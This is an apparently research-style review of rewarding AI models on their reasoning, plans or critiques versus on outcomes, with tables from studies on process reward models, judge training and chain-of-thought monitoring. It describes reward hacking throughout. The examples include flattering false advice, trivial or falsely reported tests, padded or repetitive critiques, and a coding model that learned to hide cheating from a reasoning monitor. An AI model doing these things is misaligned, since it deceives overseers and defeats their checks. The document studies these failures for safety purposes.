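The chatbot trained on immediate ratings resembles a MONA agent with a badly informed overseer, because someone rates its advice by how helpful it looks. Suppose one chatbot tells an evaluator that B has 8K, and another says that C does. The evaluator is 90% convinced about B and certain about C. The evaluator expects B to score 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.80. C scores 1,010/1,438 ≈ 0.70 if B does have 8K and 1 if it doesn't, so the evaluator expects C to score about 0.73. The evaluator therefore rates the false claim about B higher. Training one step at a time can't prevent this, because the chatbot can carry out the whole exploit in a single reply.

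Farquhar and colleagues discuss RLHS by name and call this kind of flattery a single-step exploit. They argue that, for future superhuman models, better oversight is a safer remedy than showing evaluators the outcome. But the table suggests that whether the outcome is safe to use depends on the task.

| | Advice on a television | Agent's own tests | Loan summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| What produces the consequences? | A simulated customer and a world model | The tests the agent wrote | A model that reads the summary |
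| Can the agent distort them? | Only through the customer's choice | Yes, by writing trivial tests | Yes, through tone |
| Can an evaluator foresee the problem? | Not without the product details | Yes, by reading the tests for variety | Hardly, because the tone is subtle |

The loan case is the most favorable to MONA. The overseer can't see the exploit, but this does no harm as long as the approval doesn't reward it. In the television case, the exploit earns reward because of the overseer's ignorance. Under the informativeness principle, the reward should depend on results if they carry information about the agent's work, but an agent that can arrange the results can make them uninformative.

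RLHS reduces this danger without removing it. It resembles the fourth method on Farquhar and colleagues' list, since someone acts on the agent's output in a simulator and the result determines the rating. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot has no incentive to distort the simulated consequences, because it can't influence the world model. However, the chatbot's recommendations can still affect what the customer buys. If the world model wrongly treats option B as having 8K, the chatbot gets higher ratings by recommending B, because every simulated customer is happy with the purchase.

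In principle, a developer could also combine the two methods by training an agent one step at a time while showing the evaluator consequences from a simulator that the agent has little power to steer. To find out what each part contributes, the developer could train the same agent with one-step and full-run credit, and with evaluators who do and don't see the consequences. Nobody appears to have published that experiment, or an independent replication of RLHS.

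## Training on scores for written reasoning and plans

A model trained on scores for its written reasoning may learn to reason better, or it may only learn to write reasoning that scores well. The two are easiest to tell apart in mathematics, where people can check the steps and a program can check the answer.

### Step-by-step feedback in mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on grade school word problems and used two kinds of scorer. An outcome reward model predicts whether a solution will reach the right answer, and a process reward model predicts whether the steps so far are correct. To train the process reward model, people compared 1,560 solutions with reference solutions and marked the first major mistake in each.

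The researchers had the model generate 96 attempts at each problem, then trained it to imitate the attempts that reached the right answer or, in other versions, the attempt that the outcome reward model scored highest. With the process reward model, they instead generated 96 candidates for each step and continued from the one it scored highest.

The table shows the results for five versions. The last column gives the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step.

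| Trained on | Final choice among 96 attempts | Wrong answers | Faulty steps behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human-written solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human-written solutions, then scores from a process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

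Training on final answers produced nearly as many right answers as training on human solutions, but more of those right answers came from faulty reasoning. In one problem about a man who changes face masks, the model multiplied the right numbers and got the right answer, 12, but wrote that there are "2 days in a day".

Uesato and colleagues claim that every model trained directly on final answers had a reasoning error of at least 12.4%. But one such model in their results had an error of 3.7%. It had first learned from human-written solutions and used an outcome reward model to choose among its attempts. The raters also disagreed a great deal. The 12.4% is the average of 2.1%, the rate if both raters had to find an error, and 22.8%, the rate if one was enough. For the version at 5.5%, the same two rates are 2.6% and 8.4%. The improvement from 12.4% to 5.5% therefore depends on errors that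 only one rater saw.

More surprisingly, the outcome reward model had partly learned to judge the process. Its predictions matched the human labels for steps 85% of the time, but matched the answer-based labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The researchers suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may not hold in other domains, where bad behavior can produce good results. For example, an assistant might raise its satisfaction ratings by manipulating users.

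*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used harder problems and far more feedback, with about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. Its process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct, then multiplies these probabilities to score the solution. Using this score to choose among many attempts solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, choosing with the process reward model gave a correct solution 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for choosing with an outcome reward model and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

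The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which only the type of feedback differed. The large process reward model supplied the labels in place of people, and step-level feedback again gave better results.

These results are only indirect evidence for outcome-masked judging, because the successful process reward model was trained on labels from people who knew the correct final answer. The labelers could tell when a solution had failed and keep looking until they found the mistake. They had no reference solution that might have biased them toward one method.

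The researchers also never trained the model that wrote the solutions on the scores, so it could not learn to exploit the scorer's weaknesses. Multiplying together each step's probability of being correct would create one such weakness, because longer solutions tend to score lower. Ten steps that each have a 98% chance of being correct score 0.82, while twenty score only 0.67. A model trained on this score could raise it by writing fewer steps, even if it left out useful checks.

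### Step scorers that grade the answer

Human labels are expensive, so developers often infer the quality of a step from what follows it. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests a common method in which a model completes the solution eight times from each step. In one version, a step counts as correct if at least one completion reaches the right answer.

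This measures how likely the model is to reach the right answer from the step, which can differ from whether the step is correct. Suppose a step is correct, but the rest of the problem is so hard that each completion has only a 10% chance of success. All eight will fail with probability 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43, so the method will label the correct step as wrong 43% of the time. If another step contains a mistake that the model repairs in 10% of its completions, the method will label that step as correct 57% of the time, and it can't distinguish the two steps because their completions are equally likely to succeed.

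Zhang and colleagues compared process reward models trained on labels from one of three sources, which were this method, a language-model judge that read each step, and the people in Lightman and colleagues' study. They tested how often each reward model picked a right answer from eight attempts and how well it found the first wrong step in a solution. They measured error-finding with an F1 score that combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on correct ones.

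| Source of the labels | Training samples | Right answers from eight attempts | Finding errors (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The scorer that was best at picking answers was the worst at finding errors. The differences in picking answers were small, and taking the most common answer did better than all three scorers, at 66.2%. But a developer who tested only how often the scorers picked the right answer would have had no reason to prefer the human labels.

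The judge and the completions labeled the same solutions, so this is fairly direct evidence that reading a step can be better than inferring its quality from results. The judge's advantage was largest on hard problems. On the easiest set, the scorer trained on completions found errors better, with an F1 of 74.0 compared with 60.9 for the scorer trained on the judge's labels. Outcomes were also useful as a check on the judge. The researchers kept only the solutions for which both methods located the error at the same step, about 40% of the data. A scorer trained on those solutions was about as good at finding errors as the one trained on all the judge's labels.

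They also found that existing process reward models often gave their lowest score to the final-answer step. If the lowest step score largely determines a solution's score, such a model is mostly grading the answer. The researchers attribute this shift toward grading answers to developers choosing reward models by how often the models pick right answers. Solutions sometimes reach a right answer through faulty steps, and a reward model that overlooks those steps does better on that test.

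A low final score is not always a sign of drift. Uesato and colleagues' process reward model estimated whether every step so far was correct. Even a perfect scorer of that kind would give its lowest score at the end of a flawed solution, because later steps can't undo the mistake. A clearer test would be to plant faults in solutions without changing their final answers and check whether the score falls.

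Outcomes may influence step scorers for agents even more. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that it is often unclear whether a single action was correct, so developers estimate this from the eventual outcome. Hiding the outcome of a new run from such a scorer does not remove the influence of the outcomes it was trained on.

### Right choices for the wrong reasons

How much this matters depends on how often good results come from bad reasoning. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in mathematics and in preference judging, where a model reads two replies, writes a critique and picks the better reply. In mathematics, right answers with invalid reasoning were extremely rare. In preference judging, critiques were flawed in 26.1% of correct choices by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33.6% by Claude 3.7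 Sonnet and 44.2% by a smaller model trained specifically to judge.

A preference judge can choose correctly without a sound basis, mainly because it has only two options. If a model understands the important difference between the replies in 60% of cases and guesses in the rest, it will guess correctly in another 20%, so a quarter of its correct choices will be lucky guesses. A guess would almost never be right on a mathematics problem with thousands of possible answers.

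In one example, a user asked about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge correctly preferred the first reply, but said both were factually accurate and praised the first for its structure. According to the human critique, the second reply contained historical errors.

These rates may be somewhat too high, because a critique counted as sound only if it matched the main points of a human critique. A judge that gave a different but valid reason would have failed. Wang and colleagues tested this method on 49 critiques they had labeled by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 45 correctly when it compared each critique with the main points of a human one, but only 36 when it assessed the critique by itself. GPT-5 mini's count fell from 42 to 24. Judges of written reasoning may therefore need a reference even when they don't need to know the outcome.

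Agent tasks probably fall between these two cases. An agent can rarely pass hidden tests by guessing, but it can pass them without checking its work, and it can refund the right amount without following the procedure.

### Rewarding the choice, the critique or both

Wang and colleagues then trained preference judges with a reward that combines the choice and the critique:

R = −1 if the output has the wrong format; 0 if the choice is wrong; 1 + λ · P if the choice is right

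P is 1 if the critique matches the human one well enough and 0 otherwise. The weight of the critique, λ, is between 0 and 1. A good critique adds nothing to the score if the choice is wrong.

This condition can protect against persuasive but unsound work. In the earlier example of false test reports, sound runs had a 70% success rate and an 80% approval rate, compared with 40% and 100% for runs with false reports. Simply adding the two scores favored sound work only if the outcome had enough weight. With Wang and colleagues' formula, the average rewards are

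sound runs: 0.7 × (1 + 0.8λ)

runs with false reports: 0.4 × (1 + λ)

Sound runs earn more whatever the value of λ. If λ is 1, for example, they earn 1.26 and the others 0.80.

The formula gives no credit for sound work that fails. This does little harm in preference judging, where wrong choices almost always came with flawed critiques. It could do more harm in coding, where Sahoo and colleagues judged that over half of failed runs had followed a reasonable strategy. For example, an agent that solved the pylint problem but chose a different function name from the one in the hidden tests would get no credit.

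Wang and colleagues report that rewarding a judge for its critiques as well as its correct choices raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 0.616 to 0.648. However, the seven scores they publish for this combined reward average 0.634, so the gain was about 1.9 percentage points rather than 3.2. The critiques changed more than accuracy did. On a validation set, a judge rewarded only for correct choices used 1,633 different adjectives and verbs, and relied on generic praise such as "comprehensive" and "clear". The judge trained with the combined reward used 4,436, and words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" became more common.

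Because human critiques are scarce, the researchers also trained a scorer to predict the combined reward for pairs of replies without a human critique. The table shows the average accuracy of two judges under three rewards for those pairs.

| Reward for pairs without a human critique | Judge based on Qwen 7B | Judge based on Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct choice only | 0.535 | 0.617 |
| Correct choice and scorer | 0.555 | 0.636 |
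| Scorer only | 0.558 | 0.614 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that using the scorer alone is unpredictable, since it gave the best result for Qwen and the worst for Llama. But Llama's drop comes entirely from one benchmark, RewardBench 2, where its accuracy was 0.356 with the scorer alone and 0.520 with the combination. On the other six benchmarks, Llama averaged 0.657 with the scorer alone and 0.655 with the combination.

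This isn't a clean comparison of outcome-masked and outcome-only rewards. The scorer wasn't masked, because it had learned to predict a reward that depends on whether the choice is right. In the first row, pairs with a human critique were also rewarded for the critique. Elsewhere, the researchers found that this mixture did worse than rewarding only correct choices on every pair.

They also trained judges of replies, not agents. A direct test for agents would train the same agent on the same tasks using the checker's verdict, a masked judge's score, or both. People would then assess the agent's work without knowing the results.

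### What the models learned to exploit

In these experiments, the judges' process rewards repeatedly rose without their critiques getting better. At first, the process reward was the share of the human critic's points that the judge mentioned. The judge learned to make too many points, and its benchmark results got worse. The researchers switched to F1, which also penalizes irrelevant points. After longer training, the judge began repeating points, and its process reward rose while its choices became less accurate. The researchers then told the scoring model to check for repetition first and give no credit if it found any.

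In these cases, the fall in accuracy revealed the problem. A record of outcomes could do the same for an agent trained on a masked judge's scores.

A scorer can also become less accurate because the model it grades has changed. Wang and colleagues' scorer got worse during training when they left it fixed, but stayed accurate when they kept updating it with new critiques. Updating it too aggressively made the judge worse. Testing a scorer once before training is therefore not enough.

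The training method can also magnify small differences in process scores. Wang and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which generates several attempts at the same task and compares their rewards. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, give the formula for an attempt's advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages it:

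advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose all eight attempts make the right choice, but only one has a critique that earns credit. If λ is 1, that attempt gets a reward of 2 and the others get 1. If λ is 0.1, it gets 1.1 and the others still get 1. Its advantage is about 2.65 in both cases, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the smaller weight. When every attempt succeeds, the process score therefore determines what the model learns, even at a small weight. Lowering λ reduces that score's influence only when the attempts also differ in outcome.

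Yang and colleagues warn more generally that rewards become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. A masked judge has much less of this evidence when it reads only the agent's reasoning or plan than when it reads tool outputs, which the agent can't easily invent.

### Rubric rewards for research plans

A research plan may take months to carry out, so a developer training a model to write better plans usually can't wait for the results. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a model on scores for plans that nobody had carried out. They used a language model to extract research goals from published papers, and a rubric for each goal listing what a good plan should include. The model being trained wrote a plan for each goal, and a frozen copy of the original model graded the plan against the rubric.

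The grader is no more capable than the model was at the start, but it has the rubric. Checking whether a plan meets a list of requirements is easier than writing one that does, so a model can learn something from its own grades. There is no outcome for the grader to see, although the rubric comes from a paper whose methods presumably worked well enough to publish.

In 225 hours of evaluation, machine learning experts preferred the trained model's plan to the original model's for 70% of the research goals and approved 84% of the rubric items. The improvement was therefore not limited to the grader's scores.

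This is good evidence that the training produced plans that experts like, but weaker evidence that the plans would succeed. In Si and colleagues' experiment, experts preferred AI research ideas to human ones until other researchers carried them out. A plan can also satisfy a rubric by briefly mentioning every likely requirement, and a frozen grader won't get better at detecting this. To detect over-optimization, a developer could have a stronger model or human experts grade some plans throughout training. If the training grader's scores keep rising while the other scores level off or fall, the training is probably raising scores without improving the plans.

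### Private reasoning and plans for review

Many models write out their reasoning, known as the chain of thought, before they answer or act. This reasoning is private in that it isn't part of the reply to the user, although a developer can read it. Some developers reward it directly. In *Judge Before Answer* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025), a language model scored the private reasoning of a model that answers questions about images. The aim was to teach the model being scored to notice when a question rests on a false premise. The reward depended on the format, the answer and the quality of the reasoning, including whether the reasoning supported the answer.

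Li and colleagues' concern was reasonable, because a model can give the right answer after reasoning that contradicts it. The trained model recognized false premises somewhat better than the original model. But the researchers didn't test the reasoning reward separately, so the improvement may have come from the other rewards or from the examples the model was first trained on.

The main objection to such rewards is that they teach a model to write reasoning that looks good. Developers read private reasoning partly to find out whether a model is cheating, because the model sometimes writes down what it intends to do. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, tested what happens when training penalizes these admissions. A monitor that read a coding model's reasoning could catch the model cheating on its tests.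 When the researchers made the monitor's verdict part of the reward, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. *VeriGate* (2026) cites this work to support a broader warning that models trained on step scores can exploit the scorer without reasoning any better.

A model's private reasoning is an incomplete record of its computation, much of which doesn't appear in the text. Training the model to satisfy a judge can make this record less reliable, particularly if the judge penalizes signs of the behavior that a monitor is meant to detect.

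OpenAI states in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026) that its automated graders do not see the chain of thought during reinforcement learning. Hiding the chain of thought is meant to keep a judge's scores from shaping the agent's reasoning, whereas hiding the outcome is meant to prevent bias in the judge. A developer can do both. A judge whose scores serve as rewards could read the agent's tool calls and their outputs but not its chain of thought. A separate monitor could read the chain of thought, as long as its verdicts did not affect the reward.

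However, the judge then has less evidence about why the agent acted as it did. If an agent skips an eligibility check, the judge may not be able to tell whether the agent forgot it or decided to ignore it, but can still see that the check is missing, which may be enough for a process score.

Hiding the private reasoning from the judge doesn't fully shield it from the effects of training on the judge's scores. In GRPO, every part of a response receives the same advantage, so a high score for a plan also reinforces the reasoning that came before it. This favors reasoning that leads to high-scoring plans, rather than reasoning that would itself score well. But if the judge gives high scores to plans that conceal a weakness, training could still reinforce the reasoning that produced them. The same model also writes both the reasoning and the plan, so training that changes how it writes one may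 change how it writes the other.

Rewarding a plan submitted for review does less harm than rewarding private reasoning, because the agent writes the plan for a reader and the developer wants it to be clear and complete. An agent's account of its own work can still mislead a judge, and a model trained on plan scores may learn to promise checks that it doesn't carry out. The developer can detect this by comparing the plan with the tool calls, and can read the unscored reasoning for signs that the agent never meant to follow the plan.
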